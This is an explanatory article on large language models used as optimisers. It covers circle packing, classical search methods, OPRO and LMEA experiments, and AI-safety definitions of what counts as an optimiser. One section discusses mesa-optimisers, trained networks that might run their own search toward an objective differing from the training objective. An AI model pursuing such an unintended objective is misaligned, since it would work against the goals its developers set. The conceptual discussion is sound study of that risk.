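# Large language models as optimisers

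## The parts of an optimisation problem

Optimisation is the search for the best of many possible solutions to a problem, where "best" means the largest or smallest value of some number. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of this search. The model proposes a solution, which a program or a person scores, and then uses the score to propose another. Its proposals can be lists of numbers, delivery routes, computer programs or written instructions for another LLM. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Algorithm Design* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 180 papers on this and related uses, most of them less than a year old at the time.

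The vocabulary comes from mathematical optimisation, which is much older than LLMs. One geometric puzzle is enough to introduce it.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

In one optimisation problem, the goal is to place 26 circles, which may differ in size, inside a square of side 1 without overlap and maximise the sum of their radii. The problem became a common test for LLM-based search after Google DeepMind included it in 2025 among the problems for AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs rewrite programs.

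The *objective* is the quantity the problem-setter wants to make as large or as small as possible, here the sum of the radii. This sum is easy to confuse with the area the circles cover. One circle of radius 0.5 and a five-by-five grid of circles of radius 0.1 both cover 78.5% of the square, but their radii add up to 0.5 and 2.5 respectively. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* that adding up radii tends to favour circles of similar size.

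A *candidate* is one proposed solution. Here it is a list of 78 numbers: for each circle i, the two coordinates of its centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and its radius rᵢ. *Constraints* are the conditions a candidate must meet to count as a solution at all. Each circle has to stay inside the square:

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ

And the centres of any two circles i and j have to lie at least as far apart as the two radii together:

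(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

That makes four wall conditions per circle and one condition for each of the 325 pairs, 429 inequalities in all.

The *search space* is the set of candidates that the problem's formulation allows, and whoever formulates the problem chooses it. It can consist of lists of 78 numbers, or of programs that compute such a list. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), an LLM writes Python programs that lay the circles out in a staggered or hexagonal grid and then adjust their positions and radii. The objective is unchanged, but a small edit to a program can move every circle at once.

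The *evaluator* is the program, test set, model or person that gives each candidate its *score*. For the circles it is a short program. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, it returns the sum of the radii for a valid packing and 0 for anything else. In *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025), the candidates are also programs, and a failed program's score depends on how it failed. A program that produces overlapping circles gets −0.1, and one that crashes or runs out of time gets −0.2.

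A score is a proxy for the objective and can differ from it, even in a problem as well defined as this one. The evaluator of OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, allows overlaps of up to one millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allows none. Wang and colleagues rightly treat the two versions as separate problems. A tolerance of one millionth lets every circle grow by half a millionth. If all the circles in a packing touch their neighbours, this adds 0.000013 to the score, which is more than the difference between the leading packings.

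The last part is the *budget*, which limits the resources a search may use. Researchers measure it in different units, which makes comparisons awkward. Berthold and colleagues typically gave their solvers 15,000 seconds per problem. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), which presents another system of LLM-written programs, instead counts program evaluations and reports that fewer than 150 were needed to overtake AlphaEvolve on this puzzle. But evaluations can differ greatly in length, because a program can run a long search of its own every time the evaluator starts it. According to Wang and colleagues, their best program needs about 3 seconds to find its packing, while ShinkaEvolve's needs about 75.

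### Easy to check, hard to find

A decent candidate is easy to write down. In the five-by-five grid, a 26th circle fits in a gap between four others with a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), about 0.041, which brings the sum of the radii to 2.541. The best known packing reaches 2.635983, less than 4% more.

That packing is trivial to check. Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, tests all 429 inequalities in exact fractions. Proving that no better packing exists is harder. Area gives a crude upper limit on the sum of the radii. The circles together cover at most the whole square, so π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1. Under that condition, the sum of the radii is largest when they are all equal, which gives √(26/π), or about 2.877. Agarwal lowers the limit to 2.717 by dividing the square into 26 polygons with one circle in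 each. A polygon with few sides wastes area in its corners, and a theorem of Euler's restricts the total number of sides the 26 polygons can have. The result is a preprint by a single author, though it comes with a program that verifies the numerical steps. Even if it holds, the limit is about 3% above the best known packing, and nobody knows where between the two the true optimum lies. Berthold and colleagues write that, for this family of puzzles, proofs of optimality exist only in trivial cases.

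Part of the difficulty is that averaging two valid packings can produce an invalid one. If two circles of equal size swap positions, the packing is still valid, but averaging the old and new lists of numbers puts both circles at the same point. Mathematicians call such a problem *non-convex*, meaning that a straight line between two valid candidates can pass through invalid ones. The search space also contains many duplicates, since renumbering the circles gives about 4 × 10²⁶ lists that describe the same packing.

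Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, a public table of records, gives 78 contacts for the best known packing, counting both circle-to-circle and circle-to-wall contacts. The problem also has 78 unknowns, so once the pattern of contacts is known, the exact positions can generally be found by solving 78 equations. The hard part is guessing that pattern.

### Local and global optima

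A candidate is a *local optimum* if no small change to it improves the objective, and a *global optimum* if no candidate in the search space is better. A walker in fog who only goes uphill will reach the top of some hill but cannot tell whether another hill is higher.

The record table appears to include an example of a local optimum. On 24 July 2026 Packomania listed a packing with mirror symmetry and a sum of 2.635977. Three days later it was replaced by an asymmetric packing with a sum of 2.635983. Programs usually refine record packings until small moves stop helping, so the symmetric packing was very likely a local optimum, and a search that had settled there would have had to accept worse packings before reaching a better one. The two sums differ by less than six millionths, which is less than half of what OpenEvolve's tolerance can add.

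Every search therefore has to divide its budget between *exploration*, trying new regions of the search space, and *exploitation*, refining a good candidate it has already found. Exploitation alone leaves the search stuck at the nearest local optimum, while exploration alone samples many regions without reaching the best point in any of them. Berthold and colleagues spent up to 5,000 seconds on quick local searches from random starting points and passed the best result to a global solver for another 10,000. Such a solver splits the search space into regions, computes an upper limit on the objective for each, and discards the regions whose limit falls below the best candidate so far. On puzzles like this one, the limits start out very loose. With 26 circles, the solver's first limit is typically 13, the value if every circle could have a radius of one half. In *ShinkaEvolve* the balance shifts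 during the run. Scores rise fast at first, then several approaches develop in parallel with small gains, and at the end restarts refine the best of them.

### Four classical methods

Some methods can prove that a solution is the global optimum, but they often need too much computation as the problem grows. Others can handle larger problems but don't offer this guarantee, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*. The four methods below generally lack the guarantee, and researchers often compare LLMs with them.

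*Gradient descent* computes the gradient ∇f(x), the slope of the objective at the current candidate, and takes a small step in the direction that improves the objective fastest. To minimise f, the new candidate is x − η∇f(x), where η sets the size of the step; to maximise, the minus becomes a plus. In the circle puzzle, the slope of the sum of the radii is 1 for every radius and 0 for every coordinate, so each step only enlarges the circles without moving them. The calculation therefore has to include the constraints, either as a penalty for overlap or through a method such as sequential least squares programming (SLSQP), which repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem in which the constraints are straight lines. Gradient methods are fast, but they tend to end at a nearby local optimum and they need a formula with a computable slope.

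*Random search* needs no formula. It draws candidates independently from a fixed distribution and keeps the best. If a fraction p of all draws is good enough, the chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected number of draws needed is about 1/p. With 78 arbitrary numbers, p is too small for this to work, because nearly every draw contains an overlap. Random search is a form of *black-box optimisation*, in which the method has access only to the scores of the candidates it tries. It is also the natural baseline because it ignores those scores when drawing the next candidate, so a method that cannot beat it is gaining nothing from the feedback.

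*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones by altering or combining the better ones, and drops the worst. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a widely used version for candidates that are lists of numbers. It draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped cloud around a central point, ranks them by score, and moves the centre towards the best. Then it reshapes the cloud, stretching it along directions that have recently improved the score and shrinking it along the others. The width of the cloud governs the balance between exploration and exploitation, and the algorithm adjusts it during the search. For the circles, CMA-ES has to estimate 3,081 numbers from the scores to describe the shape of the cloud alone.

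*Bayesian optimisation* is for problems in which each evaluation takes a lot of time or money, such as running a chemical experiment or training a neural network. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model quickly gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty s(x) for any untried candidate x. The next trial is the candidate that maximises some combination of the two, such as μ(x) + κ·s(x), where a larger κ means more exploration. The method then updates the model with the new score and repeats the cycle. Bayesian optimisation would be an odd choice for circle packing, since checking a list of 78 numbers takes far less computation than deciding which list to check.

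Zhang and colleagues cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single algorithm performs best across all classes of problem. A method does well on a particular problem because it has a built-in assumption that happens to fit that problem.

### Where a language model fits in

An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It generates text by drawing a token at random from the predicted probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The *temperature* T controls how much the output varies. Each token's probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is the network's raw value for that token, so a T near 0 almost always yields the most likely token, and a higher T raises the probability of unlikely ones.

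Because a model's output varies, the same request can produce many different candidates. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It is random search with a better distribution. The candidates come from the model's *prior*, which is what its training leads it to propose before it has seen any scores. A model trained on textbooks and code can start from a grid or write a program that calls SLSQP instead of choosing 78 numbers at random, so p is larger. As in random search, though, the scores are used only to select the best candidate. A *search loop* also uses them to guide new proposals, in a repeated cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting. Whether the loop improves on best-of-n enough to justify the extra resources is an empirical question.

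An LLM can fill several roles in such a loop. The most direct is the *proposer*, which produces new candidates. The prompt lists earlier packings with their scores, and the model outputs 78 new numbers. Liu and colleagues reserve the label "optimiser" for roughly this role, though which roles deserve the name is debatable. A proposer can also work from criticism instead of just a score. For example, if the prompt says that circles 4 and 17 overlap near the left wall, the model revises only that packing.

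The model can also write a program that searches for a packing, rather than propose one itself. Ordinary code then produces the numbers, and the evaluator scores the program by what it finds. Liu and colleagues call this the role of a designer. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from the case in which a classical algorithm controls the search and uses an LLM for one component, such as generating the first population or mutating a candidate.

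The remaining two roles concern the score. As a *predictor*, an LLM estimates what the evaluator would return, so that the search can skip unpromising candidates and use its evaluations on the others, like the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation. As a *judge*, the LLM is itself the evaluator. A wrong prediction wastes some trials, but the real evaluator still determines the score, whereas a wrong judgement makes the score itself wrong. Judges are for problems in which no program can compute the score, such as rating the quality of an essay. The circle problem doesn't need a judge, because a program can score a solution by checking 429 inequalities and computing a sum.

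## What makes a language model an optimiser

Liu and colleagues call an LLM an optimiser when it uses the scores of earlier solutions to propose new ones. The word has a longer and more disputed history in AI safety, where researchers worry that training could produce a network with an objective nobody gave it. They needed a way to tell whether a system is optimising, and their definitions differ on whether LLMs qualify.

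### Why effects are not enough

One definition, based only on results, is that a system optimises an objective to the extent that the objective ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or acted randomly. Daniel Filan rejects this definition in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* with two counterexamples. Water is far more likely to stay in a bottle with a cap than without one, but the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. One could exclude the cap because "rigid object" is a simpler description of it than "optimiser", but that would not exclude the liver, which is hard to describe simply. A person without a working liver would earn nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising their bank balance.

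The definition also wrongly excludes some optimisers, as Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a solver has an identical backup that starts if the solver fails. Deleting the solver would not change the result, so by this test it optimises nothing, even though it finds the solution itself.

The definition is far too broad for LLMs. A model that had memorised the record packing of 26 circles and output it on request would count as an excellent optimiser without having searched for anything.

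Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a system's source code without running the system, because one reason to identify optimisers is to avoid running dangerous ones. When reviewing the post later, Filan did not know of any such definition.

### Search guided by an internal objective

The best-known attempt to define optimisation by its mechanism is in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The elements can be outputs, plans or policies (rules for choosing actions). Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through a network's possible parameters, and a planning algorithm also qualifies. A bottle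 cap does not qualify, and an image classifier generally doesn't either, however few errors it makes.

Training can involve two optimisers. The *base optimiser* is the training algorithm. If the trained network also runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective may differ from the one used in training.

They also give a toy calculation of when training would favour such a network. It measures optimisation in bits, each of which halves the search space. Training has P bits to spend, and producing a network that can do x bits of searching by itself costs f(x) of them. The remaining bits go into ready-made rules, spread over the N different situations that the network has to handle. Each situation then gets this many bits:

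(P − f(x))/N + x

As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the network's own search matters more. LLMs train on an enormous variety of text, so the argument suggests some pressure towards internal search. But the argument doesn't account for the fixed number of layers an LLM has to produce each token, which leaves little room for a long search. Hubinger and colleagues concede that their model rests on questionable simplifications. They also concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser. Without one, and with so little that anyone can read from a network's weights, it is hard to say whether a particular network is an optimiser.

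### Convergence despite disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines optimisation by how a whole physical system behaves over time, regardless of its internal structure. An *optimising system* tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, to one in a much smaller *target configuration set*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It minimises (x² − 2)², starting from x = 1. The slope there is 4x(x² − 2) = −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004, and repeated steps lead to 1.41421. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the following steps correct for the change, whereas most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if their data were altered. Flint's basin of attraction includes every number the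 computer can store, which is too broad. The same code ends at −1.41421 if it starts from −1, and if it starts from 100, each step overshoots further than the last.

By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimising system. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that escapes does not come back. A feed-forward network that recognises faces isn't an optimising system either. A person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is one, but Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the person's liver is the part that optimises, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

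Systems can differ in how cleanly they divide into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, which Flint calls *duality*. They also differ in *robustness*, the range and size of the disturbances they can absorb, and in *retargetability*, whether a tiny change would give them a different target. A robot that moves a vase is easy to retarget by changing a few memory cells, unlike a ball rolling into a valley.

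This definition's weak point is that it depends on time. A program that finds the lowest point of a parabola by solving a single equation has no running estimate to disturb, but it still solves an optimisation problem.

### Selection, control and learned answers

Abram Demski thinks the word "optimiser" covers two kinds of process, selection and control. *Selection vs Control* describes selection as a process that can try any element of the search space, gets feedback on each one it tries, and is judged only by its final output. A control process can take only one course of action. For example, a heat-seeking missile can adjust its flight using its sensors, but it cannot fly several routes and keep the best.

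Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls a single real game by selecting among many simulated continuations. An efficient search also contains something like a controller, because it must decide which candidate to try next, and each evaluation uses resources it cannot recover. Demski objects that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser leaves out control without search, and so excludes systems such as plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments. But Demski also suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

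Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of optimisation. *Direct optimisation* solves each problem afresh by searching for the x that maximises f(x). *Amortised optimisation* learns a mapping from problems to answers, using many problems paired with good answers, and then applies it to new problems. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but the mapping can then be reused many times. In the circle puzzle, running SLSQP from a starting layout is direct, and writing down a hexagonal grid because such grids usually work is amortised.

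With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one would perfectly model the solutions in its training data, which would not help if none of them were good enough. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own answers, loosens this limit because those answers can go beyond anything a human wrote. Millidge still counts the usual result as amortised, because the model repeats and generalises behaviour that scored highly in training rather than searching for a high score on each new problem. Hybrids of the two types are common. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, used learned networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to choose a move.

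The forum post *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* notes that direct optimisation is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by optimisation. But direct optimisation can run in ordinary code next to a network, whereas a mesa-optimiser is by definition the learned network itself.

### Five cases

In the table below, the "no" verdicts on the bottle cap come from Flint and from Hubinger and colleagues. Most of the other verdicts come from applying the definitions to systems that their authors did not discuss. A *reasoning model* is an LLM trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers.

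| Case | Flint: optimising system? | Hubinger and colleagues: optimiser? | Demski: selection or control? | Millidge: direct or amortised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No. Escaped water does not return. | No. It contains no search and no objective. | Neither. It has no options to compare and no sensors. | Neither. Its designer did the optimising. |
| LLM answering once | No. Nothing pulls a bad answer back towards a good one. | Unknown. It depends on what the network computes internally. | Control. There is one attempt and no score. | Mainly amortised. The answer comes from a learned mapping. |
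| Best-of-n sampling | Weakly. Later draws can replace a lost candidate. | Yes for the sampler with its evaluator, unknown for the LLM. | Selection, in its simplest form. | Both. The draws are amortised and the comparison is direct. |
| Search loop with an LLM as proposer | Yes, if the scores recover after someone damages the stored candidates. | Yes for the loop with its evaluator, unknown for the LLM. | Selection, with the LLM helping to control what to try next. | Both. The loop searches afresh, using learned proposals. |
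| Reasoning model that writes and runs its own solver | Yes for the model and computer together, if the solver converges. | Yes for the solver, unknown for the LLM. | The solver selects, and the model controls the sequence of runs. | Both. The solver is direct, and the choice of solver is largely amortised. |

Best-of-n sampling is the least clear case under Flint's definition, because the individual candidates don't change. The stored best candidate does change, and it can recover if it is lost. Suppose 1% of draws are good enough and the budget is 500 draws. The chance of ending with a good candidate is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If someone deletes the stored candidate halfway through, the remaining 250 draws still succeed 91.9% of the time. With a budget of ten draws, there would be hardly any tendency to end with a good candidate. Best-of-n is simpler to classify in Demski's terms, because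 it is a filter, which Demski describes as the most basic kind of selection, with limited power because it gets only one round.

Answering once and reasoning at length are also not sharply distinct. An LLM that is printing 78 coordinates cannot go back if one of them is wrong. If it writes out its working, it can notice an overlap and start the layout again, which is a small amount of the self-correction that Flint's definition requires. Millidge, writing before reasoning models appeared, described this kind of step-by-step prompting as a very basic form of direct optimisation. A reasoning model's long working gives it more room to correct itself.

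When a language model runs a solver, whether it counts as an optimiser depends on what the system includes. If the system includes the computer running the solver, it contains both the search and its objective. If the system is only the network, both are outside it, and the evidence shows only that the network can write a solver.

### The model, the loop and the evaluator

The same ambiguity affects every search loop. The system that packs circles, for example, could take three forms: the LLM alone, the LLM in a loop that stores its candidates, and the same loop with an evaluator.

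Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, it is unknown whether the LLM alone is an optimiser. Adding a loop without an evaluator does little to change this. The system produces and stores many packings, but nothing ranks them, so the model's prior determines which packings come next. If the prompt states the objective in words, however, the model may estimate which packings are better and so act as the evaluator too. Once a separate program computes the sum of the radii and the loop keeps the best packings, the system has an explicit objective and a search guided by it. If the scores also recover from disturbance, the system satisfies Flint's definition too.

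The whole system would still be an optimiser if random edits replaced the LLM, as in classical evolutionary search, though it might need vastly more evaluations. Calling the system an optimiser therefore doesn't tell us how much the LLM contributes. The evaluator determines the target. If it returned the sum of the squared radii, the same loop would move towards packings that cover more area, with no change to the model's weights.

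Claims about "LLMs as optimisers" often conflate these systems. A record packing is evidence about the whole arrangement, and much of the search may happen in ordinary code. ShinkaEvolve's best circle-packing program, for example, runs without the LLM. Such results can't show that the network itself contains a search or an objective. Nor does the absence of an internal search show that the whole system isn't an optimiser, because the network can still be part of a loop that optimises strongly for whatever its evaluator rewards.

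### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The "unknown" entries in the table concern what happens during a *forward pass*, one run of the network from input to output. The most concrete evidence comes from *in-context learning*, an LLM's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, can do this by carrying out gradient descent.

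Their task was linear regression. The prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden rule y = Wx, and the network has to predict y for a new x. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from W = 0 with step size η, gives after one step

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

so its prediction for the new x is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

This is a sum of the known answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. A self-attention layer, the main component of a transformer, computes much the same thing. It compares the new token with each earlier token and adds up the earlier tokens' contents, weighted by how closely they match. Without the softmax, a step that normalises the weights, the layer can reproduce the formula exactly.

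To test whether training produces such a layer, Von Oswald and colleagues trained one on randomly generated regression tasks and compared its predictions with those of gradient descent on 10,000 new tasks. The predictions were almost identical. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the error unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the two methods got worse together. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a faster variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

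The paper calls these networks mesa-optimisers. The label fits a single layer poorly, since the layer computes one weighted sum and compares no candidates. It fits better when the layer is repeated, because applying the trained layer many times, with a damping factor, kept reducing the error just as gradient descent did.

Von Oswald and colleagues restrict their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems, which leaves open whether large models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, explain why it is hard to extend the findings to real LLMs. The small networks trained only on regression prompts, whereas an LLM picks up in-context learning while learning to predict ordinary text. Shen and colleagues also calculate that the hand-built solution, scaled up to LLaMa-7B, an LLM from 2023, would need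 key and query matrices with more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices have far fewer. The objection about zeros is weaker than it looks, because many other weight settings carry out the same computation.

Shen and colleagues have a stronger argument based on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order. But when they showed LLaMa-7B eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed. This rules out an exact match with full-batch gradient descent, though not with every algorithm that could be called optimisation.

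Later work has broadened the theory but has not closed this gap. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends it to classification and to softmax attention, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews proofs that the best possible network of a simplified kind performs one gradient step per layer. But *Learning without training* (2025) still calls implicit gradient descent a hypothesis and notes that studies of standard transformers have mostly used prompts of input-output pairs. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether plain self-attention is suited to in-context learning on general tasks.

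In-context learning can also be explained without an inner optimiser. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that any model trained to predict sequences from a mixture of sources has to use the context to infer which source produced the sequence. Ordinary training is then enough to make predictions improve later in the context. Their experiments use synthetic data. Their account doesn't rule out gradient descent as the mechanism, but it does mean that in-context learning alone is poor evidence for an inner optimiser.

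Even if LLMs do run gradient descent on their prompts, in these studies it reduces the error in predicting the examples' answers. Given a list of packings and their scores, such a process would learn to predict the score of another packing. The model would still have to turn that prediction into 78 new numbers to propose a better packing.

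## Proposing solutions from a list of scored attempts

The simplest way to use an LLM as a proposer is to show it earlier candidates with their scores and ask for a better one. Yang, Wang and colleagues named this method Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO) in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023). OPRO has no search algorithm beyond keeping a sorted list, so the model must supply whatever rule turns past scores into the next candidate. The original experiments used models that are now three years old, so the reported numbers are out of date, but later work still builds on the design.

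### The loop

OPRO starts from a few candidates, often random ones, and their scores. Each step then runs as follows:

1. A program writes a prompt with a description of the problem in ordinary language, the 20 best candidates so far with their scores, and a request for a new candidate that beats them all. The list runs from worst to best, so the best candidate comes last.
2. The model answers this prompt eight times, which gives up to eight new candidates.
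3. The evaluator scores them.
4. The program adds them to the history and picks the 20 best for the next prompt.

The loop stops when the model no longer finds improvements or when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

Yang and colleagues tested most of these choices on one application, the search for good prompts. Listing the candidates from best to worst, or in random order, slowed progress and led to worse final results than listing them from worst to best. The researchers suspect that LLMs imitate whatever is near the end of a prompt. Hiding the scores while keeping the order also hurt results, so the model was using the scores as well as the order.

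Drawing eight answers per step, rather than one, makes the search more stable. Early in a run the list contains mostly bad candidates, and a single answer that imitates them can send the search in the wrong direction. But with a fixed number of evaluations, drawing more answers per step leaves fewer steps in which to learn from the scores. Among 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 answers per step, eight worked best overall.

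All eight answers come from the same prompt, so they differ only through random sampling, and the temperature controls how much they vary. At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, the model often repeated the same proposal for tens of steps. At 1.5 and 2.0, it more often ignored the list. Yang and colleagues chose 1.0 and kept it fixed throughout the run, whereas CMA-ES keeps adjusting the spread of its samples. Small changes seem to matter little, since *Meta-Prompt Optimization for LLM-Based Sequential Decision Making* (2025) reports almost no effect from drawing the last of the eight answers at temperature 0.

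### Fitting a line

The first test was linear regression with two unknowns. A program generated 50 points from a line y = wx + b, with x running from 1 to 50 and a little noise in y. The task was to find the w and b that minimise the sum of squared errors. The prompt contained neither the points nor the formula, because an LLM that has the formula can often calculate the answer directly.

Suppose the true line is y = 15x + 14, and ignore the noise. The error of a pair (w, b) is then

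E = 42,925(w − 15)² + 2,550(w − 15)(b − 14) + 50(b − 14)²

and the list in the prompt might end like this:

| w | b | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 | 666,600 |
| 18 | 16 | 401,825 |
| 17 | 16 | 182,100 |

The last two rows differ only in w, and the error more than halves when w drops by one. An obvious guess is to keep lowering w. Suppose the eight answers are (16, 16) three times, (15, 16) twice, and (16, 15), (17, 15) and (14, 16) once each. The evaluator returns errors of 48,225, 200, 45,525, 176,850 and 38,025, in that order. The next prompt therefore ends with (15, 16), and in the updated list the error rises again when w goes below 15. The model still has to find the right b.

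Yang and colleagues started each run from five random pairs with both numbers between 10 and 20, and repeated each setting five times. When the answer was (15, 14), inside the starting region, GPT-4 tried 17.2 distinct pairs on average before it reached the optimum. When the answer was (36, −1), far outside the region, it tried 116.4. GPT-4 also repeated many pairs. The distant case took about 50 steps, or some 400 answers, so most of those answers must have been repeats or unusable. The models' output sometimes described a pair as new when it had already been tried.

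Seventeen trials is better than guessing, since trying the 121 pairs of whole numbers between 10 and 20 in random order would take about 61 attempts on average. It is still slow for optimisation, because the error is a quadratic function with six coefficients, so six well-placed trials and some algebra give the exact minimum wherever it lies. The experiment is decent evidence that GPT-4 could use a list of scores to work out which direction to search in, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 did so efficiently.

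The models could get stuck even on this smooth bowl, typically when every w in the list was too small and every b too large. In the example above, the pair (14, 39) has an error of 10,425. Raising w alone to 15 increases the error to 31,250, and lowering b alone to 38 increases it to 10,525. The error falls only if both change, but the models tended to change one number at a time. They had more trouble with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a narrow curved valley. When its minimum was at (20, 400), the search often stalled near (0, 0), because a big jump towards zero had at first lowered the function's value.

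### Routes through cities

In the travelling-salesman problem, a candidate is an order in which to visit a set of cities, and the objective is to make the round trip as short as possible. Yang and colleagues placed cities at random, made five instances of each size, and found the optimal route for each with Gurobi, a commercial solver. They report the gap, the extra length of a route as a percentage of the optimum. For comparison, they also ran two rules of thumb. *Nearest neighbour* always travels to the closest unvisited city. *Farthest insertion* builds a tour one city at a time. At each step, it finds the position where each remaining city would add the least length, then inserts the city that would add the most even at its best position.

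| Cities | Nearest neighbour | Farthest insertion | text-bison | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 15 | 9.4% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 16.0% | 0.2% | 30.4% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 19.7% | 9.8% | 219.8% | 133.0% | 11.0% |

All three models, including Google's text-bison, found the best route in every 10-city instance. Luck doesn't explain this, since ten cities allow 181,440 round trips and GPT-4 needed fewer than 80 proposals on average. At 50 cities no model found an optimum. GPT-4's routes were on average 11.0% longer than optimal, compared with 9.8% for the farthest insertion heuristic, but five instances are too few for that difference to be good evidence that either method is better. The other two models produced routes more than twice the optimal length.

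The prompt for this task lists the cities' coordinates, so unlike the regression task, this is not black-box optimisation. A model could put neighbouring cities next to each other in a route without using the scores. The experiment did not include a run without the list of earlier routes, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's result came from feedback.

Yang and colleagues say they designed OPRO to show that prompting alone can optimise different kinds of objective, not to beat specialised solvers on such problems or gradient methods on continuous ones. They expected it to fail on large problems because the description would no longer fit in the prompt.

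### Searching for a better instruction

OPRO's main application was finding instructions for another LLM. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each candidate is a sentence placed at the start of the answering model's reply, and its score is the share of problems the model then gets right. The best-known result is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the test problems, against 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", the standard instruction at the time, and 34.0% with no instruction.

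With 1,319 test problems, chance alone moves such a percentage by about one point, so the improvement is real for that model. It also carried over to two other sets of maths problems, where accuracy rose from 85.7% to 95.3% and from 44.9% to 54.3%. The loop seems to have contributed too. When Yang and colleagues had the proposer write 50 instructions all at once, none beat the starting sentence, which scored 60.8% on the test set. OPRO reached 76.3% by its fifth step, after 40 proposals.

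The result is weaker evidence about optimisation in general. The answering model's accuracy varied erratically with wording. "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" gave only 49.4%. When accuracy varies this way, trying many instructions helps even without much understanding of why one works. The gain also depended on the answering model. For text-bison, the best instruction from OPRO reached 68.5%, compared with 65.6% for the best one from earlier work, and two of the four proposers failed to beat that earlier instruction.

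The search also overfits somewhat. To save money, it scored each instruction on about 260 training problems, so a typical score was off by two or three points, and picking the best of up to 1,600 instructions favours those that scored well by chance. On a second benchmark, Big-Bench Hard, training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. The published GSM8K table lists the instruction with the highest *test* accuracy for each pair of models, which inflates the reported results a little more.

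### Recombining and mutating solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Evolutionary Optimizers*, instead prompted the LLM to carry out the steps of an evolutionary search. Their system, LMEA, keeps a population of 16 routes. The LLM chooses parents from the population, combines them (*crossover*) and alters the result (*mutation*), repeating these steps until it has written 16 new routes. LMEA then keeps the best 16 of the old and new routes. The prompt does not include instructions for carrying out a crossover, whereas in classical evolutionary search a programmer has to write that operation for each type of problem. LMEA also raises the temperature by 0.1 after 20 generations without improvement.

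With GPT-3.5 and 250 generations, LMEA found the optimum in 18 of 20 instances with 10 or 15 cities, according to the paper's table. At 25 cities, its average gap from the optimum was 18.7% for evenly scattered cities and 10.1% for clustered ones. Simple insertion heuristics had gaps between 1.4% and 3.6%. A full run on a small problem took about half a day.

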